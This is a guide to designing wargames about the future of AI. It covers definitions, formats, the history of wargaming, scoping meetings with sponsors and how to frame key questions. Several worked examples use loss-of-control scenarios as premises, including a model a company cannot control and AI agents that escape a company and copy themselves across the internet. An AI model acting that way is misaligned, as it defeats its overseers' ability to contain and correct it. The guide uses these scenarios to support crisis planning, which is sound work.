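# Designing wargames about the future of AI: scoping, key questions and intended effects on participants

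## What a wargame is and who takes part in one

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people take on roles, make decisions in those roles, and deal with the consequences. Armed forces have used wargames for about two hundred years to train officers and find weaknesses in plans. Since 2017, a small number of researchers have used them to think about advanced AI. Participants play the American president, the Chinese government or the head of an AI company, and work through ten or more years of imagined events in an afternoon.

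A wargame does not have to be about war, and businesses and emergency services play them too. General Carsten Breuer, Germany's chief of defence, led the federal crisis team during the coronavirus pandemic. In the foreword to the Bundeswehr handbook on wargaming, he recalls that his team used the old Prussian wargame method to think through the next wave of infections.

### The necessary parts

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as a scenario-based model of warfare in which events and the players' decisions shape each other. A later definition by Longley-Brown, printed in Wargame Developments' *Wargaming*, does not require warfare, only a structured adversarial situation whose outcome depends on what the players decide.

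For games about AI, the most useful definition of a wargame is probably the one in NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook*, because it covers any kind of competition and includes tests that a designer can apply. The first test is that human players must make decisions. The second is that something must make those decisions hard (the handbook calls this "friction"), such as an opponent, a shortage of money, missing information or a negotiation. The third is that the players must face the consequences of their decisions and then decide again.

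A wargame needs a scenario and roles. The scenario sets out the date, the events so far and what each side controls. A role gives a player a part to play, with goals and powers that differ from those of other players. Roles lead players to work out what the people or organisations they represent would do, instead of discussing what they themselves think ought to happen. In a game about AI, for example, the person playing a company has to work out what it would do when a rival is three months ahead.

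Players also need to know that a bad result will not count against them. NATO's wargamers have found that some players refuse to make any decisions because they fear being judged, and the game cannot proceed without those decisions.

### Near neighbours

A computer simulation runs a model without anyone making choices along the way. Programs can play out thousands of simulated campaigns, and NATO Allied Command Transformation values the data but calls such exercises wargames only if human players make the decisions that drive the model. By that rule, a run in which language models fill every role is a simulation. A game in which people make the decisions and a computer works out the results is a borderline case. In 2011 British government scientists took a program called the Peace Support Operations Model to Afghanistan, where planners at a coalition headquarters used it to try out courses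 of action. The program modelled how military and civilian activity would interact with factors such as religious belief and economic conditions, and experts in the room added what they knew. The UK Ministry of Defence counts this as a wargame, and it also meets NATO's criterion because the planners made the decisions.

The ending of a written scenario is fixed before anyone reads it, and some short games come close to this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes games whose outcomes the designer has generally fixed in advance, as in a Choose Your Own Adventure book. Players choose only among branches that somebody has already written, so nothing they do can surprise the designer.

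A forecast estimates how likely an event is, while a wargame can show only that it could happen. In 1902–03 two Russian naval captains played out a future war with Japan, and the report on their game argued that Japan's best opening was a surprise attack without a declaration of war. Japan opened the war that way at Port Arthur in February 1904. The match is striking, but one correct prediction is little evidence of how often such games are wrong. There is some evidence, though, that role-play can work as a forecasting method. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) cites experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices alike did badly at predicting decisions in a conflict by imagining themselves in the other side's place. Groups that acted out the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions. Those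 predictions could be checked against real outcomes, which is not yet possible for a game about the 2030s.

The hardest boundary to draw is between a wargame and a plain discussion. In a seminar game, a facilitator leads experts through a situation while they argue about what they would do and what would follow. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists this as the loosest type of wargame, even though it has no formal adjudication, the step in which somebody decides what the players' actions lead to. The UK Ministry of Defence requires that players face consequences over time, and otherwise considers the exercise only a discussion. This stricter rule seems better for AI games, where a facilitator can easily ask players what they would do and then show the next prepared slide regardless of their answer.

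### Formats, from an hour to a week

The smallest format is the decision game. The facilitator hands out a short prompt, players write down what they would do, and the facilitator asks them why. It takes one or two hours, needs less preparation than any other format and works nearly as well online, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues. Often nobody adjudicates, because the answers are only used for discussion, and a decision game without adjudication barely meets the definition of a wargame. Designers still find it useful for exploring which scenarios deserve longer treatment.

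Most games about AI are tabletop exercises with a scenario, a few teams and often a single facilitator who also decides the outcomes. The best documented is Intelligence Rising, which began at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. An abbreviated version takes about three, and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* that attempts to shorten it had failed: "it just doesn't work". Preparation time is harder to estimate, because the first complete structured version came out of a five-day workshop in 2019 but followed two years of looser play.

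In a matrix game, a player announces an action and gives specific reasons why it would succeed. The other players give reasons why it would not, and a short discussion settles the result, sometimes with an agreed probability and a roll of the dice. (Gruetzemacher and colleagues use the name differently, for games that resolve actions on a scoring grid.) Domaingue notes in *Use Matrix Games in Training* that several rounds fit into two to three hours. The format needs few written rules, so an organiser can adapt it to a new subject fairly quickly.

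Megagames divide several dozen players, and sometimes a few hundred, into teams in one building for a day, while umpires move between the tables. No team sees the whole situation, and players spend much of the game walking across the room to bargain. Role-plays about AI have approached the lower end of that scale. Intelligence Rising, for example, has had between 20 and 60 players at conferences.

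The longest wargames last several days, occasionally more than a week. They can represent complicated interactions in far more detail than shorter ones, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimate that planning them takes from months to more than a year. They also require a lot of time from experts, both as players and as members of the "white cell", the group that adjudicates.

How long a wargame takes to prepare depends heavily on how much existing material the designer can adapt. At ten in the morning on 2 August 1990, the day Iraq invaded Kuwait, the American Joint Staff asked the designer Mark Herman for a wargame of the crisis. Play began by three that afternoon because Herman could modify a board game he had already published about war in the Gulf.

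### One turn, and the debrief

Play starts with a briefing. NATO Allied Command Transformation advises facilitators to explain each team's goals first, then the story so far, what players may do in a turn, and how they will learn the results. It suggests sending reading material one to two weeks ahead and assuming that many players will not have read it; a practice turn helps more than the reading.

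The game then repeats the same sequence each turn. In the AI role-plays that Avin and colleagues ran, each turn stood for one or two years and began with negotiation, followed by private actions, public actions and an update on the state of the world.

Suppose the year is 2029 and the facilitator tells the players that an American company has a system that can do much of its own research. The teams negotiate. The American government asks the company for access, and the company says it will think about it. Each team then commits to an action. The company privately spends its budget on more computing power and leaves its security unchanged. The Chinese government, also in private, orders its intelligence service to steal the system. The American government publicly announces a licensing law.

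The facilitator now has to adjudicate the theft. They judge that it has a good chance against weak security and roll a die, and it succeeds. At first, only the Chinese team learns this. In the public update, the teams learn that the licensing law is in force, that two years have passed, and that a Chinese laboratory has made surprisingly fast progress. The next turn begins from there. The company now faces a rival that it helped to create by saving money on security, and no designer had to write that into the scenario.

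The UK Ministry of Defence distinguishes free adjudication, where the adjudicator uses professional judgement, from rigid adjudication, where fixed rules and data produce the result. In between, an adjudicator may apply the rules and then overrule them, or the players may settle the outcome together. Wargame Developments (2019) describes an old way to keep moves secret, the back-to-back game, in which each side moves its pieces on its own copy of the terrain, out of the other's sight, and an umpire decides what each side would know.

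Designers have to balance the number of turns against the time players need to think in each one. With too few turns, players never face the consequences of their decisions.

When the last turn ends, the players step out of their roles for the debrief. In the games that Avin and colleagues describe, the facilitator reveals whatever was still hidden, and the players assess how well they served their role's goals. They also say what surprised them and where they disagree with the facilitator's rulings, which matters a good deal when one person has decided every outcome. A written survey also helps, because confident speakers, who in international groups are often the native speakers, tend to dominate a discussion.

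### The people

A wargame project starts with a sponsor, the person or organization that has the problem and usually pays for the work. In an interview by Kucukaksoy (2023), wargamers at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre describe headquarters coming to them with a fairly open "What happens if...?" question. The designer turns the sponsor's question into roles, rules and a scenario. Large projects add a developer, who tests the game on trial players, and a director, who is responsible to the sponsor for the whole project.

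On the day of the game, the facilitator keeps time, explains the rules and answers questions. Facilitators should not steer players, even when one is clearly making a mistake. In big games, a separate adjudicator decides the results. In AI tabletop exercises, the facilitator normally does both jobs, which avoids paying a second person but gives the facilitator a great deal of influence.

The players supply the decisions, so their knowledge limits the game. Avin and colleagues noticed that many players had some idea of what a president wants and can do, but knew much less about the head of an AI laboratory. In at least 39 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, some of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

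Note-takers write down what the teams decide and why. Analysts plan beforehand which observations would answer the sponsor's question, and afterwards work out whether they did. NATO Allied Command Transformation recommends one or two analysts per team of players in an analytic wargame, which a sponsor commissions to get information. Analysts matter less in a learning wargame, which is meant to benefit the players. Small games often have neither note-takers nor analysts, which leaves a poorer record. Intelligence Rising's facilitators had a form to fill in after each game, but they completed only 17 forms for the 43 games under review.

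### From Prussia to AI

The modern wargame comes from Prussia, where an officer named von Reiswitz and his son worked out rules for representing troop movements. In 1824 they showed their *Kriegsspiel* ("wargame") to General von Müffling, the chief of the general staff. "This is not a game!" he said. "This is training for war!" Müffling introduced the game to the army, and other countries copied it.

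By 1905 a British general, J. M. Grierson, was running a five-month game of a war between Germany and France. The Admiralty had expected to move the army across the Channel in seven days with 42 ships. In the game it took 34 days, and only 22 ships were operating by the tenth day. The UK Ministry of Defence credits this game with helping to put British troops in the right place in 1914. That may give one game too much credit, but the shipping figures alone would have justified playing it.

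During the Cold War, wargames expanded to include diplomacy. In the mid-1950s, Herbert Goldhamer and Hans Speier developed political games at RAND, an American research institute. Teams played governments in an international crisis, and referees ruled on their moves. By the 1960s, analysts were also gaming nuclear catastrophes. Games about AI owe more to these political games than to Prussian wargames, since their players mostly bargain, threaten and legislate. In the Ministry's view, military wargames of the Cold War became formulaic and kept to narrow scenarios, and their sponsors seldom released the findings.

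Role-play about AI began in July 2017, when Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried an exercise with Shahar Avin of CSER. It had three players and, by CSER's account, "did not end well". Avin then developed the idea into Intelligence Rising with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. The charity Technology Strategy Roleplay has managed the game since 2022.

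Intelligence Rising was still running in 2025, when Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to bring it to officials in Washington. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own tabletop exercise. RAND has returned to the field on a larger scale. According to its *"Day After" AGI Games*, RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work) has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, companies and academics.

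Avin and colleagues take from earlier writers on gaming a set of conditions under which role-play is worthwhile, and AI meets them rather well. The outcome depends on several parties who react to one another. For example, whether a company slows down depends on what it thinks its rival will do, and the rival is making the same calculation. The parties want different things, and nobody has a full list of their options. Large changes are also expected, so past trends are a poor guide.

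Because there is no precedent, the facilitator has to decide what happens based on his or her own beliefs about the world. An umpire who rules on a torpedo attack can look up how torpedoes have performed, but there is no record of what a government does when a private company announces a machine that can replace most of its civil service. Avin and colleagues acknowledge that the results of the early free-form games depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs.

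## The scoping meeting

The scoping meeting is the first working meeting between the sponsor and the designer. They agree on what the game is for, who will play and what will happen to the results, and the designer writes these decisions down for the sponsor to approve. Work on roles, rules and the scenario starts afterwards.

The designer needs the meeting because the game addresses the sponsor's problem. *Design*, from the American Naval Postgraduate School, follows the wargame designer Peter Perla and treats game design as a form of communication. In a professional game, the message comes from the sponsor, and the designer has to understand it before deciding how to convey it to players.

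An official who asks for "a wargame about AI" may want to find the gaps in a plan for handling a cyberattack by AI agents, to learn how another government might react to an export ban, or to persuade ministers to take AI more seriously. Each purpose needs a different game with different players, and a designer who guesses the wrong purpose may not find out until the day of play.

### Who attends

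The UK Ministry of Defence advises keeping the meeting small, because design by committee can do more harm than good. For a typical defence wargame, it lists the sponsor or an authorised representative, the game director, the designer, a simulation expert and an analyst. In a very small game, one person may be designer, simulation expert and analyst. An AI tabletop exercise usually runs without a computer model, so someone who knows the technology well could take the simulation expert's place. NATO Allied Command Transformation would also include the event manager, since poor logistics can ruin a well-designed game.

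The guides disagree about whether the sponsor has to come in person. NATO's wargamers recommend that a very senior sponsor appoint a well-informed representative with the power to make decisions, and meet the team only at important points. Stephen Downes-Martin, then a professor at the US Naval War College, wanted the sponsor to attend. In *Your boss, players and sponsor* (2012), he recalls that a sponsor's staff told him their superior's top priority and saw no need for him to meet the sponsor. He refused to continue until they met. The sponsor then flatly contradicted his staff, and a game based on their account would have been useless to the sponsor.

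That is a single anecdote, but the interview Downes-Martin has in mind takes only about an hour, while a large game takes months. He adds that if the sponsor cannot spare an hour, the game is probably not important to the organisation, and the designer can decide how much effort it deserves. He also wants the sponsor's action officer (the subordinate who will handle the project from day to day) to attend and hear the sponsor's reasons directly.

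Some work comes before the meeting. *War Gamers' Handbook*, by Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues, describes how requests are handled at the US Naval War College, whose wargaming department ran about forty projects a year. When a request arrives, a faculty member contacts the sponsor's staff, and the two sides may exchange e-mails for several weeks. The UK Ministry of Defence also advises the team to talk to people who have run a similar game, ideally before design begins.

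### The interview

Downes-Martin gives the designer four questions and insists on their order. (He writes about the game director, but in a small AI game the designer normally does that job.)

The designer begins by asking the sponsor, "What do you want?" The sponsor has usually answered this in the original request, and the designer does not argue with the answer.

The designer and sponsor spend most of the hour on why the sponsor wants the game. Any stated aim is broad enough to cover many topics, and the sponsor cares about only some of them, so the designer keeps asking why each answer matters. Downes-Martin gives an example from a game about sea bases, which are groups of ships that do the work of a military base on land. The sponsor first said that a sea base was easier to protect. If the designer had stopped there, the result might have been a game about guarding ships. Asked why this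 was important, the sponsor said that a sea base was easier to disperse. Asked again, he said he wanted to keep his options for projecting force as flexible as possible.

The same method works on a request about AI. Suppose a ministry asks for a game in which a company loses control of one of its models. The designer asks why, and the ministry says the minister would have to respond within a day. The designer asks why that is a worry, and the ministry says nobody is sure whether it can order a company to shut a model down. The game therefore needs an official with doubtful legal powers, a company that may refuse an order, and turns that each cover hours, rather than a scenario that runs to 2040.

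In this part of the interview, the designer also finds out who else will see the results and when the sponsor needs them. There is no rule for when to stop asking why, and Downes-Martin calls that decision an art. The answers form a lattice, Downes-Martin notes, because separate lines of reasoning often meet again further down.

The next question is "Why don't you have it?" An important problem that remains unsolved usually has a history. Somebody may have tried and failed to solve it, or two departments may each believe the decision belongs to them. Sponsors do not always volunteer this information, and it can change who needs to be invited.

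Finally, the designer asks, "When are you rotating out of here?" Military officers often change posts every year or two, and a sponsor who has left cannot use the results. To find the time available, Downes-Martin takes the time until the sponsor leaves and subtracts the time the sponsor needs to influence other people with the findings. If a sponsor leaves in nine months and needs three to persuade colleagues, the designer has six months for design, play, analysis and the report. The designer also asks when the action officer is leaving. Civilian sponsors change jobs too, and a designer of AI games should also ask about elections and budget deadlines.

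### What else the sponsor and designer have to settle

The interview should establish a purpose, an audience and a deadline. Several practical matters remain, and most are easier to settle now than later.

One matter for the scoping meeting is the number of key questions. NATO's wargamers limit a game to three or four objectives. If the sponsor has more, the designer should cut some or propose a second game. Burns and colleagues start with the sponsor's problem and derive a purpose from it, then objectives, and then, for each objective, research questions that players' decisions could inform. They want the objectives to be specific and measurable, which makes it easier to tell afterwards whether the game achieved them.

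If the game is meant to change its participants, the sponsor also has to say how they should change. In the UK Ministry of Defence's steps for designing a training game, the designer identifies the people to be trained and the decisions they will face, then the effects the game should have on them, and only then chooses a scenario.

The sponsor then has to be realistic about who can attend and for how long. In the sample agreement that Burns and colleagues print, the sponsor invites the participants, and the college adapts the design if the sponsor cannot find enough of them. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an empty team or a missing expert can invalidate a whole game. If nobody who has worked at a leading AI company can attend, the designer should know this before writing three company roles. The designer should also know how much time the players have, because a four-hour game is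 impossible if senior people can attend for only two hours.

The confidentiality rules have to be clear before anyone sends invitations, because players who learn them after they have spoken have good reason to feel cheated. The Naval War College's proposals state the game's classification level, which is its official level of secrecy. A civilian AI game needs a simpler agreement about whether the report will name participants, whether anyone may record the session and whether the sponsor may publish. An employee of an AI company may speak freely in a private session but say almost nothing if a journalist might read the transcript.

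The designer should also ask what will be done with the results, and by whom. The results of two historical games in the previous section were handled very differently. One of the people behind Grierson's 1905 game made sure its findings reached the floor of Parliament, and changes to Britain's mobilisation plans followed. Admiral Rozhestvensky, who umpired the Russian game about a war with Japan, was senior enough to be heard, but as far as the UK Ministry of Defence can tell, he ignored the game's report.

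Lastly, they have to agree on how they will recognise success. The Ministry has the sponsor judge after the game whether the objectives were the right ones, while the wargame team judges whether the game met them. This division is useful because a game can meet its objectives and still be a waste of time. For an AI game, a sign of success could be that the ministry has assigned the shutdown decision to a named official within three months. Participants' enjoyment is easier to achieve, but it is weak evidence that the game helped with the sponsor's problem.

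### What goes on paper

After the interview, Downes-Martin has the designer write a paper of one to three pages, which the sponsor corrects or signs. The paper must use complete sentences, without bullet points or military jargon, because the designer works out the game from its wording. The nouns identify the actors the game must represent, the verbs what those actors do, and the adjectives how they do it. For example, "AI incident response" doesn't specify who acts or what they do, while "The ministry must persuade a reluctant company to shut down a profitable model" contains two roles, a decision and a conflict.

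The Naval War College's document is longer and resembles a contract. Burns and colleagues divide it into an external proposal for the sponsor and an internal one about staff and rooms, which the sponsor does not see. Their sample is for a 2013 game about how a naval commander fights when communications are failing. The first planning conference took place on 5 November 2012, and the second, eight days later, was to settle the purpose and objectives. The game was scheduled for the week of 29 April, with about 40 players and perhaps 20 experts to help adjudicate, and the report was due on 3 July.

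The most useful part of the sample lists who does what. The sponsor states the problem, ranks the objectives and invites the players. The college drafts the objectives and the design for approval, plans how to collect data, and writes the report. The sponsor can still make large changes to the purpose after the second conference, but the college then gives the sponsor an estimate of how much they will delay the game.

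The college does not require a signature on its proposal, but Downes-Martin wants one on his paper. A signature seems worth the slight awkwardness, because the designer can show the signed document when a new superior arrives or when the sponsor has a new idea in the week before play.

### How the three handbooks treat this stage

NATO's handbook is the simplest to follow. Before design can continue, the sponsor has to state a problem, which means saying what is wrong, such as that staff do not understand how to use cyber operations. The sponsor and the wargaming team then agree on an aim, objectives, desired outcomes and milestones. The outcomes include the game's products and their intended use. The handbook suggests one slide for each item and accepts that an unclear sponsor may need several meetings. Later, the team briefs the sponsor again to check that the aim and timetable are still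 right.

Burns and colleagues go into more detail and allow more time for this stage, six to eight weeks in a project that typically takes nine months. They are also the most explicit about why sponsors struggle to state their problem. A sponsor may not understand it, may have misconceived it, or may have skipped ahead to a solution. The college's team reads existing work on the subject to avoid spending months on a question that others have already answered.

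The UK Ministry of Defence's handbook gives less guidance on the conversation with the sponsor than on how to use what comes out of it. It has separate design steps for training games and games for analysis. The designer of a training game starts with the people to be trained and then works out what experience they need. The designer of a game for analysis starts with the study question, then identifies the things to study, and then the data that would help explain them. The scenario comes only fifth in the training list and sixth in the analysis list. Both lists end with a record of every decision and the reason for it.

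This order is easy to get wrong in a game about AI, because the scenario is the part people most want to write. Burns and colleagues allow one exception. If the sponsor's problem depends on a particular scenario, the designer has to build the game around it. The exception covers a government that wants to rehearse its response to one specific kind of attack, but not a sponsor who has only read an exciting story about the future.

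For an AI tabletop exercise of a few hours, the full American procedure would be excessive. NATO's four items fit on a page or two, and the designer can add the Ministry's step on intended effects and the Naval War College's list of duties. But all three handbooks come from military organisations with permanent staff and assume that the sponsor knows roughly what a wargame is. Sponsors outside the armed forces often don't, and even military sponsors may need an introduction. The first two chapters of the UK Ministry of Defence's *Influence Wargaming Handbook* (2023) are meant to help potential sponsors see what a game could do for them.

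### The boss, the players and the sponsor

People with the authority to overrule a good brief can still harm the game. Downes-Martin compares the designer's boss, the senior players and the sponsor to the witches in *Macbeth*, because a designer who takes their advice for the wrong reasons will come to a bad end. He thinks most of them interfere because they want to help and have the authority to step in.

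He argues that these people usually lack expertise in designing games, and that those who once had it have lost much of it after years in management. He adds that they have a stake in the result, so their influence over the design makes the findings less credible even when their suggestions are sensible.

To show how serious this is, Downes-Martin borrows three risk factors from the physicist David Goodstein, who found them in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The offenders thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expected to reproduce an experiment exactly. Downes-Martin thinks all three may apply to anyone with a stake in an important wargame.

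The evidence for some of this is thin. He supports the claim about lost expertise with a chapter from a book on leadership, and the claim that senior people are overconfident with a magazine article. Goodstein's factors describe people who committed fraud, but many honest researchers presumably work under the same conditions. The point about reproducibility is the strongest of the three. Two runs of a wargame never go the same way, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether somebody has distorted one.

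The boss is dangerous because he or she can join the sponsor in second-guessing the designer, even during the game, when there is no time to work out how a change will affect the rest of the design. Downes-Martin's main safeguard is to keep the boss informed of the sponsor's objectives from the start. If a request for a change comes anyway, the designer should explain the likely damage and say that the report will have to record who asked for the change and its effect. If the boss still gives a direct order, the designer carries it out.

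Senior players can do similar damage from inside the game. Downes-Martin once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, and the game's director did not stop him. This seriously harmed the results for the sponsor, a serving four-star officer. In an AI game, a famous researcher might declare the scenario's timeline absurd and persuade the other players to use a different one.

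Downes-Martin's remedy is to recruit senior players rather than simply invite them. The designer meets each candidate while the design is still open, explains the objectives, adopts any good ideas, and asks for a commitment to play the game as designed. If a candidate refuses, the designer finds someone else. If an accepted player later tries to change the game, the designer asks the player to stop and, if that fails, halts play and calls in the sponsor.

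Sponsors cause trouble by pushing for an answer and by being absent. An absent sponsor may leave every decision to a subordinate and then reverse them shortly before the game. The interview, the signed paper and the question about departure dates are meant to prevent this.

Downes-Martin is equally suspicious of the designer. He wants the designer to have no career interest in the outcome, and the designer's organisation to get its funding from a source the sponsor does not control. A small charity that runs AI games may find this impossible if one funder pays for most of its work and has strong opinions about AI risk. In that case, the charity should at least state in its report who paid and what they asked for.

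The weak point of his scheme is that the designer decides what counts as interference. A senior player who says that no company would behave in a certain way may be right, or may be protecting a reputation. Recruiting players early helps because they can raise objections while the designer can still act on them. The written record also helps because readers of the report can judge the changes for themselves.

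### Four difficult sponsors

Some sponsors want a game to confirm what they already believe. The UK Ministry of Defence rules this out and gives the example of FMC Corporation, an American maker of armoured vehicles. At the end of the Cold War, FMC commissioned a game about merging with a division of General Dynamics, a move it had been discussing for more than two years. In the game, FMC's team could not make a deal and concluded that a different company would be a better partner. The head of FMC, who an employee said had come up with the idea of the merger, rejected this and told the team to think again. They replayed the game several times with different assumptions and reached the same result, and he finally asked why nobody had told him the merger was "such a dumb idea".

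The game succeeded because the team kept reporting a result that its sponsor disliked. Repeating a game with new assumptions is a good way to check whether the result holds, but not if the sponsor plans to stop at the first answer they like. Outsiders can't tell which of these is happening. A designer can find out at the scoping meeting by asking the sponsor what result would surprise them and what they would do about it. A sponsor who can't think of such a result probably wants a presentation of what they already believe rather than a game that tests it.

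Other sponsors are sincere but ask the wrong question. Burns and colleagues warn that sponsors often describe symptoms without stating the cause. A ministry might ask for a game about whether to restrict open-weight AI models, which anybody can download and run. When the designer asks why the ministry has no policy yet, the answer may be that two departments disagree about who would enforce one. The designer then needs players from both departments, and the technical details of the models matter much less. Sending the sponsor a draft problem statement to correct is more tactful than announcing this discovery in front of the sponsor's staff, and it gives the sponsor time to think.

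A third difficulty comes from sponsors who want research and training from a single session. Most games provide a little of each, but Francis McHugh of the Naval War College advised designers in 1966 to choose one as the main purpose, and the UK Ministry of Defence repeats his advice. The two conflict in practice. A ministry might want to teach its junior officials about AI and also find out how the government would respond to a serious incident. Junior officials benefit from the game, but their decisions are poor evidence of what a minister would do. If the facilitator stops play to explain how export controls work, the players learn more but the evidence gets worse. The designer can ask whether the sponsor would rather lose some of the training or some of the evidence. If the sponsor wants to keep both, two smaller sessions will work better than one compromise.

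The last kind of sponsor does not need a game. *Design Phase*, opanalytics.ca's notes for a wargaming course in Australia, describes design as starting after somebody has chosen wargaming as the main method, so the scoping meeting is the last convenient moment to choose something else. A sponsor who wants a number, such as the cost of a policy, needs a model. One who wants expert opinions on a narrow subject needs a workshop, which Burns and colleagues also offer and often use to prepare for a later game. NATO's wargamers think games are most valuable early in a study and generally unsuitable as its final step. By that standard, it is too late for a game if a department has finished its AI strategy and wants to prove that it works.

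Sometimes a sponsor only wants to show people what a wargame is. NATO's wargamers accept this but still ask for a problem statement, such as "too few leaders understand the value of wargaming". This is a modest and honest purpose, but citing the demonstration later as research would be misleading.

### When to refuse

Before accepting each request, the chair of the Naval War College's wargaming department asks whether a game suits the problem and whether the department has the people to run it. Downes-Martin expects the designer to make a similar judgement after the interview, and to tell the sponsor if another method, or a combination, would work better. Neither treats refusal as a failure, and a designer who recommends a workshop instead has still solved part of the sponsor's problem.

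Most obstacles justify a delay or a smaller game. If the sponsor has no clear problem, the designer can hold another meeting. If the right players are unavailable, the designer can wait for them or change the roles. If there are only three weeks, the designer may be able to run a one-hour decision game instead of a full exercise. If the sponsor hands everything to a junior member of staff, Downes-Martin says the designer's organisation should decide whether it wants the game for its own reasons.

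A designer should refuse the project if the sponsor insists on deciding the result but wants to present the game as an open inquiry. No change of format can fix this, because the participants would lend their names to a conclusion they did not reach. The designer should also refuse if the sponsor will not let the report mention changes the sponsor imposed, since that record is readers' main protection.

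Military designers cannot always refuse a project, so Downes-Martin ends each dispute with a direct order and a note in the report. An independent designer of AI games has no commanding officer and can refuse. Refusing is much easier at the scoping meeting than two months later, when the designer has spent part of the fee and thirty people have kept the date free.

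## Key questions: what a game can and cannot answer

A key question is one the sponsor wants the game to help answer, worded so that the players' decisions are relevant to it. Many of the most interesting questions about AI make bad key questions, because what players do in an afternoon should not change anyone's mind about the answer.

A question suits a game if it meets three conditions. The answer has to depend on what people decide, and not only on how the technology works. Their decisions have to affect one another, because if they don't, interviews are an easier way to study them. And play has to produce something a note-taker can record as evidence for or against a possible answer.

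Elizabeth Bartels, a wargame researcher at RAND, warns sponsors in *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (2016), an article for the website War on the Rocks, that a wargame is not the best way to get a number. Grierson's game about crossing the Channel is consistent with this warning, even though its most useful result was a number of days. The exact figure hardly mattered, because any figure far above the Admiralty's estimate would have ruled out the plan.

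### Three questions about AI

Many sponsors would most like to ask when human-level AI will arrive, but a game cannot tell them. The date depends partly on decisions that affect one another, such as how much companies spend on computing power and whether governments slow them down. It also depends on how hard the remaining technical problems are, which no player knows, so the designer or the adjudicator has to assume how much progress a given sum of money buys. If the teams build human-level AI in 2031, that date mostly reflects this assumption. Forecasters are a better source for a sponsor who needs a date. A designer can still use the date as a premise and ask players what a government would do if it believed that human-level AI was a year away.

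A game is much better suited to the question "Would this treaty hold?" The survival of an AI treaty depends on whether governments cheat, inspect, retaliate or leave, and each government decides partly by guessing what the others will do. The situation also comes up readily in play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list international agreements, and challenges to their robustness, among the recurring themes of Intelligence Rising.

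Answering "Would this treaty hold?" requires a probability, which a few games cannot reliably provide. If a treaty survives five games, it may be strong, or the games may have ended before anyone had much reason to cheat. "How could this treaty break down?" is a safer question, because one game can provide a useful answer. Suppose the Chinese team withdraws because the treaty limits large data centres but does not mention smaller ones that work together. The drafters can then check their text for that gap. They cannot learn from the game whether inspectors would find a hidden data centre. That is a technical question, and the designer needs an estimate from another source before play starts.

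A game is best suited to the question "What would ministers need to know first?", because the players' own behaviour is the evidence. They receive news of a crisis, and the note-taker writes down what they ask. Ministers also argue with one another, so the finance minister's first question may change what the defence minister wants to know. Because confident speakers tend to dominate, each player should write down a first question before anyone speaks.

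This question has two weaknesses. The players have to resemble ministers, because AI researchers will ask about the model's training when a minister might ask who is in charge. Players also don't always ask for what they need. They may not ask whether the phones still work, although that may matter more than anything they do ask about. An observer who knows the subject should therefore record what the players overlooked.

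### Four types of policy game

Bartels sorts games for policy research into four types by what the sponsor wants to learn. To compare them, suppose a government is worried about AI agents that escape a company's control and copy themselves across the internet.

A system exploration game helps a sponsor who does not yet understand the problem. The question might be "Who would have to act to contain the agents, and what would they need from each other?" The players should be experts who each know a different part of the answer, for example from a cloud provider, an AI company, the police and the national cyber agency. The game produces evidence of how these experts understand the problem. The player from the cloud provider might say that the company cannot close a customer's account without a court order, which nobody from the government had considered. But if all the experts share a false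 belief, the game's findings will include it.

An alternative conditions game compares decisions made in different circumstances. For example, it could test whether ministers would contact China sooner if they knew that the attacker was an AI rather than a foreign army. The designer runs the same game with several similar groups and tells only some of them who the attacker is. Who the players are matters less than whether the groups are comparable, so a room of generals cannot be compared with a room of students. The evidence is the difference between the groups' decisions, and the designer needs a fair number of groups to tell a real difference from chance.

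A sponsor who dislikes all the existing options can commission an innovation game to explore a question such as "What could a government do about escaped agents that is not in its current plan?" The game needs inventive people with practical knowledge, and opponents who try to defeat each idea. It produces new options and some early signs of weakness, but no proof that an option would work. One session may not produce much. The US Naval War College's games between the world wars influenced American tactics in the Pacific. In an article on games in military education, Bartels argues that the new ideas came from running games many times, with different scenarios, roles and rules, while a permanent staff compared the results.

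In an evaluation game, the sponsor already has a plan and wants to know whether it is good enough. The sponsor might ask, "Can the government isolate an infected data centre within six hours if its owner objects?" The players should include people who would carry out the plan and a capable team with good reasons to resist it. The evidence is the specific failures that occur, judged by a standard the sponsor set beforehand. A failure is usually more informative than a success, since a plan may succeed only because the opposition was weak. Bartels tells sponsors to expect their own side to lose sometimes, and to treat a loss as a chance to learn.

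A designer who confuses these types can collect the wrong evidence. If the sponsor wants to evaluate a plan but the designer invites a dozen experts to explore the problem, the sponsor will get a long list of considerations and still not know whether the plan works. The types also suit different stages of a project. An exploratory game is useful at the first meeting about a new problem, when it is too early for an evaluation game, but is of little use to a department that has nearly finished its plan.

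### From a wish to a page of notes

Sponsors rarely arrive with a question of any of these types. Suppose a government tells a designer it wants to "get ready for AGI". In the interview, officials explain that the country's hospitals and tax office depend on a model rented from a single American company, and that they fear losing access to it.

The designer can now propose a key question: "If the company cut us off during a crisis, what would ministers give up to get access back?" This identifies who decides (ministers), what they decide (what to give up) and why they cannot wait for a committee to report (the crisis). The designer then works out which decisions would answer the question and what to record about each one.

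| Decision in the game | What the note-taker records |
|---|---|
| Ministers accept the company's terms, find another supplier or do without | The first option they discuss, the one they choose and their reason |
| Ministers decide what to offer the company | Each offer, who objects to it and who claims the authority to make it |
| The company decides which customers to serve first | What it asks for, and whether a better offer changes the order |
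| The American government decides whether to intervene | What it wants in return, and how long the other teams wait for it |

Designers can often spot a bad question when they try to fill in the last column. If they cannot fill it in, nothing the players do will help answer the question. If the notes would look the same whatever the players did, a briefing could deliver the same content more cheaply.

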